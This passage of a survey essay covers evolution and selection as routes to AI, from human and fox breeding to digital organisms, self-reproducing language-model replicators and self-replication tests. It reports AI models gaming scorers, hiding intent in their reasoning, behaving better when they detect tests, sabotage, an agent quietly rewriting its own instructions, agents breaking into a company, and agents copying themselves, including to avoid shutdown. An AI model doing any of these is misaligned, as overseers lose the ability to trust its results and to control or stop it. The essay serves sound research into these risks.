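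Humans are the standard example of an inner failure. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but few people try to pass on as many of their genes as possible. They want things like food, sex and company, and pursuing these usually led to surviving children in ancestral conditions. People knowingly use contraception to have sex without reproducing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used the example of contraception in his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*. An engineer who wanted a creature to spread its genes might give it that single goal and let it reason out the rest. Such a creature would have no reason to use condoms. Yudkowsky argues that evolution selected only for reproductive fitness, yet did not produce minds with that goal. Hubinger and colleagues use the decision not to have children instead, and say in a footnote that this is only "an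 evocative analogy", which they do not expect to survive intense scrutiny.

### Replies to the analogy

The comparison between human evolution and AI training has been scrutinised mostly in arguments about the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical stage at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour does not. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* summarises the argument that alignment does not happen by default, because humans did not adopt the target of evolution, the only process known to have created general intelligence. One case can show that alignment isn't guaranteed, but it provides very little evidence about how likely alignment is.

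Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human case is no evidence about AI. Each person's brain learns throughout life, so a modern human is the result of a new training run on different data, rather than a system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one, as people often describe it. If modern humans have different desires from their ancestors, that doesn't show that a trained system changed its behaviour in new surroundings, because the two sets of desires came from separate training runs.

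Pope's other main point is that evolution worked on two levels, the genome and learning within a lifetime, with vastly unequal resources. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which evolution changes the genome once. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost when the animal died. Pope calculates that even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000, it accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. To repeat this, an AI developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective did not mention human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Pope considers this a terrible way to build AI, even for someone who cares only about performance.

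These are real differences from the way companies train language models, but they don't justify Pope's further claim that evolution shouldn't be used even as an illustration. The two processes can still share a weakness, and the red-door problem can arise without a second level of learning or a billionfold imbalance.

Pope's argument is also less reassuring about evolved AI than about trained AI. A search for learning algorithms, such as Clune proposes, would be much closer to the arrangement Pope warns against, though developers could still supervise the learners it produces and score them on human values.

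*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes the premise that evolution failed to align humans, on the grounds that humans have been enormously successful at spreading their genes. That is true so far, with about eight billion people alive, but the original argument was about what people aim at. When conditions change, the same aims can stop producing the same result, and in more than half of the world's countries women now have too few children on average to replace the population. Whether humans count as an alignment success therefore depends partly on whether one looks at their number of descendants or their motives.

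### Foxes bred for tameness

Breeders have often obtained the behaviour they wanted without understanding what they changed. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies to Müller and colleagues that people bred dogs by their outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He accepts that breeding AI in this way is "not without risk".

The best-documented case is an experiment that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, in the Soviet Union. Lyudmila Trut, who later led the project, described its first 40 years in *American Scientist* in 1999. Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from a fur farm. An experimenter tested each cub monthly from the age of one month by offering it food and trying to stroke it. The team ranked the foxes at about seven months and bred from only the tamest, usually no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of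 the females. They did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that differences in tameness would mainly reflect inheritance.

By the sixth generation, some cubs whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, and the team added an "elite" class for them. The elite made up 18% of cubs in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70% to 80% by the time of Trut's article, after 30 to 35 generations. The breeding also changed the foxes' physiology. After 12 generations, their blood levels of stress hormones were roughly half those of unselected farm foxes.

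Trut also reported floppy ears, curly tails and patches of white fur, which many biologists took as evidence that selection for tameness produces the typical features of domestic animals. Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019). The founding foxes descended from animals that Canadian farmers had bred since the late nineteenth century, and some of the supposedly new features, including spotted coats, had appeared on those farms decades earlier. The experiment therefore did not start with wild foxes and is weak evidence that selection for tameness produces the other features, although the criticism does not cast doubt on the increase in tameness.

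The fox breeders tested for almost exactly the behaviour they wanted, which was calmness when a person came near. Breeders of an AI system might not be able to do this. A fox that was calm only during its monthly test would also have passed, but it would have needed a way to recognise the test, and inheriting a generally lower level of fear is much simpler. The foxes were also kept in cages under constant human control. Ecoffet and colleagues contrast them with "killer bees", which came from an attempt to increase honey production and spread beyond their breeders' control.

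### What clean tests can rule out

Even if a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, testing can miss rare failures. A system that fails at random in a proportion *p* of uses will pass *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. For 10,000 tests, this probability is 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. Passing all 10,000 tests therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. A rate just under that limit would still mean about 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

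| True failure rate | Chance of passing 10,000 tests | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1,000,000 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 1,000 |

The table also shows how weakly selection acts on rare failures. The tests remove nearly every variant that fails once in a thousand uses but keep nine out of ten that fail once in 100,000. If the rarer failure comes with a small gain in score, selection will favour the variants that have it. It would take about three billion tests without a failure to show, at the same confidence, that a system fails less than once in a billion uses, and any change to the system could make that result out of date.

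A spelling checker could fail 300,000 times and do little harm, but that many failures could do serious harm in a system that controls dangerous equipment. The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. If a system can recognise tests, as Ofria's organisms did, we learn almost nothing about its behaviour in real use by running more of the same tests.

### Trained models that exploit or recognise tests

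Large language models have recently shown both kinds of failure. Gradient training, not evolution, produced these models, so their failures are evidence that optimising behaviour against a score can cause similar problems whatever the method.

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. When the task was to make a program faster, o3 sometimes took the right answer from the scoring program and tampered with the timing. On a broader set of tasks, it exploited the scoring in only 0.7% of attempts. METR suggested that o3 might have done so more often on the research tasks because it could read their scoring code.

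Punishing visible signs of misbehaviour can make it harder to detect. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model with a penalty whenever its written reasoning mentioned an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it. As in Ofria's first attempt, the filter removed only the candidates whose fault was visible.

Models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. In another 2025 study, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.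 But the trained model's output also included more remarks that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that a model behaved well only in the kinds of situation its training had covered. After the model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversational tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The researchers had deliberately given the model information about ways to cheat, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

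The most serious incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Control and creativity in open-ended search

In the cases so far, the breeder knew what behaviour to test for. An open-ended search, such as POET with its changing obstacle courses, is meant to keep producing things that nobody specified. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of such a search to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives and must wait to see how people respond.

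The designer's ideal objective can differ from the explicit incentives in the algorithm, and both can differ from the incentives that the resulting agents acquire. In an ordinary search, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal, but in an open-ended search it may be little more than a guess about what leads to interesting results. For example, if we imagine that evolution's ideal objective was beneficial intelligence, its explicit incentive was still only to survive and reproduce, so it did not reward intelligence directly.

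Tighter control of such a search could remove the reason for using it. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a society in which scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, perhaps including a recipe for a weapon. In another, a central agency assigns all research and restricts what scientists may share, and they might discover very little.

Ecoffet and colleagues also see a benefit when agents depart from their incentives. Humans can pursue love, justice and creativity because their desires differ from what evolution selected for, and these pursuits would not have survived if humans had ruthlessly maximised reproduction. This is a fair point about humans, but it offers a breeder little reassurance, since an agent that departs from its incentives need not move towards anything people value. Ecoffet and colleagues note that it might if moral truths exist and reasoning leads to them,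 which philosophers dispute.

They made few firm recommendations and proposed experiments instead. One would run a search for a while, split it into several copies with different random numbers, and measure how far the results diverge. Another would test whether a search can find good solutions of the wanted kinds without ever producing a good solution of a forbidden kind.

Edward Hughes and colleagues support the approach, but their paper *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) lists among its risks that agents may carry the wrong goal into new situations or satisfy the wording of a goal while missing its purpose. They hope methods for safe exploration in reinforcement learning will help.

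Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adapt Hughes's definition of open-endedness to explain why a single safety test is not enough. Let *L*(*t*, *s*) be the average error that an observer who has watched the system until time *t* makes in predicting what it will produce at a later time *s*. An open-ended system meets two conditions:

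- **Novelty:** for every *s* after *t*, there is a still later time *u* at which *L*(*t*, *u*) > *L*(*t*, *s*). An observer who stops watching will always meet something harder to predict.
- **Learnability:** if *t* < *s* < *u*, then *L*(*s*, *u*) < *L*(*t*, *u*). An observer who watches for longer predicts better. Random noise fails this condition.

A safety assessment made at time *t* is therefore a poor guide to what the system will produce much later. The definition does not imply that later products will be dangerous, since a system could keep producing unpredictable but harmless music forever. Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two must worsen the third. They support this with examples rather than a proof, and better monitoring might sometimes improve safety with little loss of speed or novelty.

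OpenClaw is an AI agent that can change its own instructions, though it is not fully open-ended. In one reported case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and its user noticed only two weeks later. A test on the first day would have missed the instructions added after it.

Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how much each product may differ from the last, and having continuous oversight by systems that evolve alongside the one they watch. The learnability condition supports continuous oversight, because an observer improves by continuing to watch. But if people select overseers by their test results, an overseer can also pass for the wrong reasons.

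## Programs and language models that copy themselves and evolve

In a breeding program, someone has to choose the score, and the ecologist Thomas Ray thought this held artificial evolution back. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argued that a simulator that does all the copying must also contain fixed rules about what to copy. Organisms that copy themselves need no such rules, and they can find ways of exploiting one another that no programmer would think of. According to *TIERRA*, a set of Stanford University course notes, Ray worked with evolution partly because no other process has a proven ability to produce intelligence.

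### Tierra

Ray's Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Each organism is a program that occupies a block of this memory and has its own simulated processor. The processors take turns running, each for a moment. Organisms therefore compete for memory and processor time, much as plants compete for space and light. Mutations come from random changes in memory and from copying errors. When the memory fills up, Tierra removes organisms, mainly the oldest and those that have made the most errors.

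Ray wrote only the first organism, a program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself. It located its own beginning and end, reserved a block of memory of the same size, copied itself there one instruction at a time and set the copy running. Then it started on the next copy. Of the 80 instructions, 48 performed no operation and only marked places in the code (Ray, 1995).

The markers deal with the problem that defeated Friedberg, which is that almost any random change breaks an ordinary program. In ordinary machine code, a jump instruction gives a numerical address, which becomes wrong as soon as a mutation shifts the program by one place. A jump in Tierra instead gives a short pattern and leads to the nearest complementary pattern. The language also has only 32 instructions, so a random change is more likely to produce something usable. Ray used a simulated computer partly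 as a precaution, because he thought that programs evolving in the code of real machines might turn into viruses that kept changing and were hard to eradicate.

Tierra prevents organisms from writing into one another's memory, but it lets them read and run one another's code. Ray programmed none of the relationships that then evolved between them. Mutants soon appeared that had lost their copying procedure and ran a neighbour's instead. These parasites were short and multiplied quickly, as long as there were hosts nearby. Hosts then evolved immunity, and parasites evolved ways around it. Hyper-parasites evolved later. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, it spent its own processor time making more hyper-parasites, and the parasites died out. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports that the remaining organisms evolved into forms that could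 reproduce only in groups, and that cheats then invaded the groups.

Organisms also became more efficient. The smallest had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to *Messenger*, a University of Delaware magazine. Some used a trick that human programmers call unrolling the loop, copying several instructions before checking whether they had finished. A program of 22 instructions multiplies very well in Tierra but has no room for anything else. Even the arms race between hosts and parasites produced only new ways of getting copied.

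### Avida and the value of intermediate steps

Avida is a later world of the same type, but unlike Tierra, it rewards organisms for computing things. Charles Ofria is one of its creators, and his digital organisms evolved over generations to pass his test of replication speed. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study how a complicated ability can arise from random mutations.

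Each population began with 3,600 identical organisms, each 50 instructions long, that could only copy themselves. They received strings of bits as input. Any organism that output the correct result of one of nine logic functions got more processor time, but only once for each function. Each of the two simplest functions doubled an organism's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. Because the rewards multiplied together, an organism that performed all nine functions would run 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

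EQU compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 where they agree and a 0 where they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Avida has only one logic instruction, NAND, which gives 0 if both bits are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five NANDs in the right arrangement, plus other instructions to move the data. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
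|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The difference between the first two rows may be due to chance. No particular simple function was essential, since populations still evolved EQU when any one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded. But when all the simpler functions went unrewarded, none of the 50 populations evolved EQU, even though they tried more genomes (21.5 million on average, compared with 12.2 million). There are about 5.6 × 10<sup>70</sup> possible genomes of 50 instructions, so an unguided search covers almost none of them.

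Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. The lineage reached EQU in 111 steps, counting only generations in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and more than halved the organism's fitness. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, the ability disappeared, so the harmful step had been necessary. Selection that kept only improvements would have discarded this lineage, just as the Darwin Gödel Machine without its archive would have lost its best agent.

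The researchers rewarded the steps that led to EQU, which could be seen as rigging the experiment. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps, and that the last row of the table confirms this. Their reply answers doubts about evolution well, but it is discouraging for anyone who wants to evolve intelligence, because the environment has to reward a long series of steps and nobody knows what the steps towards general intelligence would be. Clune's idea of generating environments automatically is an attempt to evolve intelligence without knowing those steps.

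### Replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written replicator, but replicators can also arise by chance. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza found some by searching randomly through Lisp programs. In the best-known recent experiment, described in *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The programs use a variant of Brainfuck, a language with very few instructions, so only 10 of the 256 possible byte values do anything when run.

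In each round, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as one program and cuts it in half again. While it runs, a program can overwrite any part of itself or its partner. Although the programs receive no score or reward, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the whole soup, because many copies of one program compress to a much smaller size than random bytes.

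Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded from several control experiments that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another. Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds, so the random starting programs rarely included a successful replicator. Even when the researchers planted a working replicator, it took over within that time in only 22% of runs, since other programs could easily destroy it first. Replicators took over at least as often in runs without random mutation as in the standard runs.

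Some of the same researchers have since argued against this conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that detects an individual replicator before it spreads. This let them compare the soup with much simpler ways of producing programs.

| How new programs arise | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs interact in the soup | 5,000,000 |
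| Completely random bytes | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

A replicator that starts with the byte 64 can line up its copy more easily, because the partner program begins 64 places further along. People who already knew how the replicators worked chose these proportions, so the comparison in the last row is slightly unfair. The proportions make a large difference. When Knierim and colleagues mutated one byte in 100 at each step, close to the rate of change in the soup, completely random replacements took 440 million tests. Replacements of which half were instructions took 4.1 million, about the same as the soup.

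A replicator still has to interact with other programs to spread, because otherwise it has nowhere to put its copies. Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators develop from smaller pieces that were already useful, as EQU did in Avida. When they blocked the copying steps that join such pieces, replicators still appeared but no longer took over the soup. The first replicator therefore seems to arise mostly by chance, which is enough only if replicators can be short.

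Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes long in a variant of it. The chance of producing one particular 25-byte string at random is about 1 in 10<sup>60</sup>, although other strings may also work. Neither version produced a replicator in billions of program runs, but replicators that the researchers planted spread readily.

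### Why artificial worlds have stalled

No digital organism has come close to general intelligence. Tierra quickly produces many new forms, then stops producing really new ones. Nobody has fully explained why, but several features of these simulated worlds must contribute.

When an organism's success depends only on copying itself, selection mostly improves copying. Tierra's organisms shrank, and in another experiment by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, which simulated a real processor called the Z80, replicators that used the processor's built-in instructions for copying blocks of memory replaced clumsier ones. Avida also rewards organisms for performing other functions, but in the experiment by Lenski and colleagues there were only nine. The lineage they traced ended up with all nine in 83 instructions, and after that it could only become more efficient. These worlds are also simple. Their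 organisms have no bodies, have little to perceive and don't learn during their lives, so everything they can do has to be in their genomes from the start.

The experiments also used very little computation. A run of Avida lasted 100,000 time units, and each organism executed about 30 instructions per unit, for a total of roughly 10<sup>10</sup> instructions across the population. Cotra's estimate for the evolution of animal brains is 10<sup>41</sup> operations. Faster computers could close part of this gap, but a world with no rewards left will probably not produce anything new however long it runs.

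Evolution in these systems may not inevitably stall. In *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics*, Guttenberg and Goldenfeld (2007) simulated digital organisms that hunt one another and found open-ended growth in complexity. They attribute this to mutation working the same way on complicated genomes as on simple ones, so growth does not get harder as it continues. This would be an important condition for an open-ended world. But a genome can become more complicated without the organism becoming more intelligent, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues still list how much complexity can arise in such systems as an open question.

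### Five ways for a language model to reproduce

A language model could avoid this slow start because it already has abilities that digital organisms never evolved. In his preprint, Hintze asked whether such a model could reproduce with heritable variation. He considered five modes of reproduction and tested three.

| Mode | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
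| Copying the weights file | The exact weights | None | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Retraining from a genome | A text | Errors in reciting the text | Replicates and improves under selection |
| Weights as the genome | The weights, with changes | Random mutations | Dies out, stops mutating or stalls |
| Teaching | A text and some of the parent's knowledge | Errors in reciting the text | Copies the text well but the knowledge poorly |
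| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a body of training text | Changes to the text | Not tested |

Copying a language model's file, which AI agents have already done in tests, is the least resource-intensive way to reproduce it, but models can't evolve if every copy is identical. If all copies in Avida had been perfect, its populations would still consist of the 50-instruction ancestor.

Hintze is the only author, and nobody has yet repeated the experiments. He had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 write the genomes and code and run the experiments, and he reviewed its work himself.

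### A genome that trains its offspring

In the second mode, the genome is a text of 1,791 characters that serves both functions of von Neumann's instruction tape. When run as a program, it builds and trains a small language model. The model learns only the genome itself, and outputs it when given the prompt "Let there be life!" This output becomes the genome of the next generation, and any errors in it are mutations. An outside program runs the genomes and prompts the models but does not inspect or alter any genome.

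Hintze followed one lineage for three generations. Of the 20 offspring in each generation, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and every mutation in the rest was lethal. He then added a passage of comments, which the computer ignores. A mutant with a change in a comment passed it to all 20 of its offspring, and one of those passed it to all 20 of its own, so harmless mutations can be inherited.

Writing a working genome takes a capable model. Hintze gave the same request to nine flagship models, and five produced genomes that replicated for at least two generations. Two of seven mid-sized open-weight models also succeeded, but none of eighteen smaller ones did. The provider's filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, although the same model had written all of Hintze's own genomes when he used it as a coding agent.

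To see whether selection could improve such a replicator, he needed one that had room to improve and could survive some mutations. The new ancestor calculated its model's settings, such as size and learning rate, from 48 short lines that he calls genes. A mutation in one of these lines changed a setting slightly instead of breaking the program. He deliberately made the settings poor, and only about 5.5% of the ancestor's offspring were exact copies.

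Each generation had 100 organisms. Each organism had a budget of 40 trillion operations, which it used first to train itself. It could use the rest to make offspring, at a trillion operations each. The next generation consisted of 100 organisms drawn at random from all the offspring. An organism could therefore gain by using fewer operations for training or by copying itself accurately. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies.

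Two mutations account for the improvement:

| Organism | Cost of training (trillion operations) | Offspring | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| After the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| After the second mutation | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

Each mutation deleted a line break, which fused two genes and disabled both. The first mutation made the model slightly larger, and the second made it learn faster. Both repaired settings that Hintze had deliberately made bad, so the experiment shows that selection works on such replicators but gives little evidence of how far it could improve them. The population also nearly died out. For three generations, only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms were viable.

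In an earlier population, Hintze drew parents according to how little training they did, without counting viable offspring. A mutant that hardly trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent places in one generation. It could not produce working offspring, and the population went extinct in the next generation.

### What selection keeps and what drifts

Hintze then added other content to the replicator's genome and followed single lineages for hundreds of steps. The first carried a shortened story by Ambrose Bierce. Selection favoured producing more viable copies per unit of computation, regardless of changes to the story. The computation needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The model also lost its attention layer, which lets a language model relate one word to others, because it could memorise a fixed text without one. The story lost words and nearly half its length.

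The second genome carried 100 facts as questions and answers, and the model also learned to answer the questions. Nothing selected for correct answers. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors and the model could answer 84 of the questions.

In the third lineage, selection depended on a task in which a small agent must catch narrow falling blocks and avoid wide ones. Its four sensors have a blind spot in the middle, so it can't always tell the two apart at a glance and has to remember what it saw earlier. The genome contained a table of 64 letters that controlled the agent's movements and its two bits of memory. A random table gets about 47% of cases right, and the best possible table without memory gets 77.5%. The lineage passed 77.5% within 8 steps and had a perfect table at step 107, after an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor.

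Hintze ran the same search on the table alone, without a language model, and it was just as fast. The language model carried the table and supplied the mutations but did not improve the search. There are 12<sup>64</sup>, or about 10<sup>69</sup>, possible tables, but the task was simple, and at each step Hintze's program scored 20 offspring and took the best that could reproduce. In this respect the lineage was closer to a breeder scenario than to free evolution.

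The part of the genome that did the copying also began to decay, since selection depended only on the score and on whether the organism had a viable child. At step 2, a mutation doubled the computation needed for training. At step 97, another damaged the code that introduced variation into the table, so that code could no longer write three of the twelve letters. Selecting for one ability can evidently lose others that nobody is checking, including ones that later improvement depends on.

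### Weights as the genome

Training a new model for every offspring takes a lot of compute. In the third mode, the offspring inherits the parent's weights directly, with a few random changes. The weights produce a text that contains both the program that makes the next copy and a control table for the same block-catching task. Hintze evolved 400 populations of 100 organisms each, at four different mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor handled half the cases correctly, and the populations improved on average to only 57% to 60%. None came close to a perfect table.

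At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out in a mutational meltdown, a danger for any small population that reproduces without sex. Harmful mutations keep arising, and eventually the last undamaged individuals leave no descendants, perhaps only by chance. Without recombination, the undamaged genome can't be reassembled from healthy parts of different individuals. The survivors reproduce less well, so the population shrinks and chance has a greater effect on which of them reproduce. The next loss therefore comes sooner, and the cycle repeats until none can reproduce.

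These organisms were especially vulnerable to mutation. Each had 10,761 weights, and at the highest mutation rate, one weight in 10,000 changed with every copy. A copy had about 1.1 changed weights on average, and two-thirds of copies had at least one. Copying code made up 70% of the text that the weights produced, so most mutations that altered the text damaged the code the organisms needed to reproduce. Lower mutation rates slowed the decline but also left less variation for improving the table.

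Twelve populations survived in another way, through a mutation that disabled the line of the program that changed the weights. The mutation arose independently in each population. From then on, every child was an exact copy of its parent, so these populations stopped evolving.

Selection tends to lower mutation rates, even when a higher rate would be better in the long run, because harmful mutations kill offspring in every generation, while beneficial ones are rare and may come too late. This happened in the earlier experiment in which the mutation rate evolved to zero. Suppose two lineages are equally good at everything, but mutations kill one child in five in the first and none in the second. The second lineage grows 25% faster per generation, and after 20 generations it outnumbers the first by almost 90 to one. The first can keep up only if a very beneficial mutation arises in time.

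In living things, the mutation rate never reaches zero, because accurate copying takes resources and the last gains in accuracy are too small for selection to act on. Computers routinely copy files perfectly. Hintze tried to prevent freezing by giving zero fitness to any child identical to its parent, but all 80 populations under this rule died out. The block-catching lineage had done better because its mutations mostly changed the control table rather than the copying code. Hintze did not find a way to design weights that mutate as selectively, though someone still may.

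### Teaching a child

All these models had at most about 1.2 million weights and had learned little beyond their own genomes. For the fourth mode, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, a general-purpose language model with 600 million weights. It is one of the smallest available and could not write a replicating genome, so he first trained it to output a memorized one.

A genome of a few thousand characters can't hold what such a model has learned from 36 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), so the parent has to write a large amount of text for the child to train on. The child starts with random weights and learns to match the probabilities that the parent gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. It also trains on the genome at intervals.

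The child learned to copy the genome well, and after at least a billion tokens of teaching, most of its offspring's genomes worked. Its general knowledge lagged far behind. After two billion tokens, it had about a third of its parent's margin over chance on seven benchmarks. For example, on a test where guessing scores 25% and the parent scores 55%, a child with a third of the parent's margin would score 35%.

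The child did worst on text unlike what the parent usually generates without a prompt, and it lost more of the facts in which the parent had lower confidence. More teaching would help, but it is unclear how much. The curve that fits the data best levels off at 41% of the parent's margin, though a straight line fits about as well. Hintze measured only one generation of children and expects each further generation to lose more. If every generation kept only a third of the previous margin, great-grandchildren would have less than 4% of the original.

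Two billion tokens of teaching took about two days on an H200, a data-centre processor that costs $100 to $200 to rent for that time, or three days on a good consumer graphics card. Teaching 100 children with ten billion tokens each would take one consumer card about four and a half years. Evolution needs many generations of such populations, so this mode is impractical for now, even with one of the smallest real language models.

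### Small replicators and large ones

A replicator needs variation to evolve, accuracy to survive, and enough offspring for selection to work on, each made with little computing power. Very small models can have all three, but only because there is so little in them to copy. Hintze thinks they deserve attention for this reason. He warns that someone could select a small replicator for exploiting a security weakness instead of catching blocks. In his own results, the search went equally fast without a language model, so including one would probably add little except the ability to keep reproducing wherever the replicator found the software and computing power it needs.

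Copying a large model involves a trade-off between accuracy and variation. Copying its weights file preserves all its abilities but produces nothing new. Teaching a child model from scratch takes enormous computation and loses much of what made the parent capable. No one can yet combine the advantages of small and large models. The smallest model that wrote a working genome has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the one that Hintze had barely enough computing power to copy by teaching.

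Hintze did not test copying the weights and then fine-tuning the copy, which might avoid this choice. Each offspring would start with everything its parent had learned and would need only one round of fine-tuning. Researchers have already built models that write their own fine-tuning data, as well as populations of models that merge and mutate their weights, but Hintze knows of no system that inherits, varies and selects the training text.

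He would call this Lamarckian self-modification, after the idea that parents pass on what they acquire during their lives, and would not count it as Darwinian evolution. But Lewontin's conditions allow any mechanism of inheritance, so a population of these models could still evolve by natural selection. Selection would still favour exact copying if most changes did harm, but a capable model would not have to change its training text at random. Language models already propose sensible changes to programs in AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. If they could choose training text equally well, lineages that kept changing might outgrow those that copied themselves exactly.

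## Tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves to other machines

Hintze's replicators ran on a computer he supplied, but an AI agent that copied itself without permission would first have to gain access to another computer. Since 2024, researchers have tested how much of this process agents can complete, usually by telling them to replicate inside an isolated test network.

### The four steps

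To set up a working copy of itself on another machine and keep it going, an AI agent has to get through four steps:

1. **Obtain a machine.** The agent may rent one, receive access to one or break into one.
2. **Transfer the model.** It copies the weights, which can take up a hundred gigabytes or more, and its harness, the program through which the model uses tools and carries out commands.
3. **Start a working copy.** It installs the software that runs the model, loads the weights and checks that the copy answers.
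4. **Keep the copy running.** The copy has to survive restarts, unpaid bills and attempts to remove it.

Hardly any test covers all four, so two studies that both report "self-replication" may have measured different things. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) also separates capability, whether an agent can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it tries at all. Most of the experiments measure only capability.

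### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems could already replicate themselves. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, points out that OpenAI and Google had given their own leading models the lowest risk rating for self-replication. The Fudan team said it followed the companies' methodology, but it used models with openly available weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion).

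The researchers gave each model a harness for operating a computer and told it to replicate. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Llama produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. Working without help, the agents first explored the computer to find out what they consisted of, then made a plan and revised it when something went wrong. They sometimes stopped conflicting programs or restarted the system to clear an error. In one variation, the agent was to copy itself if it detected that it was about to be shut down. In the other, it had to instruct its copy to make a further copy.

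Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 76% for Llama and from 60% to 98% for Qwen. More importantly, the agents already had access to the place where the copy would go, so the experiment tested only the second and third steps. Language models also had plenty of practice moving files and starting programs from a command line.

Pan and colleagues followed this in March 2025 with *Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems Achieve Self-Replication with No Human Intervention*. They tested 32 systems and reported that 11 could replicate. One of these, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, succeeded in 70% of trials, again with direct access to the target.

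### RepliBench

In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, which tests the parts of self-replication one at a time. Its 20 task families cover four domains: obtaining computing resources, obtaining the model's weights, setting up copies on other machines, and keeping access to those machines. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families.

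That score counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in 7% of independent attempts will solve a task at least once in ten tries with probability 1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup>, or about 52%. A score just above 50% can therefore belong to a model that fails more than nine times out of ten.

The leading models did well at obtaining computing resources, for example at navigating cloud providers' websites. They had more trouble setting up copies and keeping access. One of the harder tasks tests whether an agent can spread copies of itself across a network, and whether a copy can then do the same.

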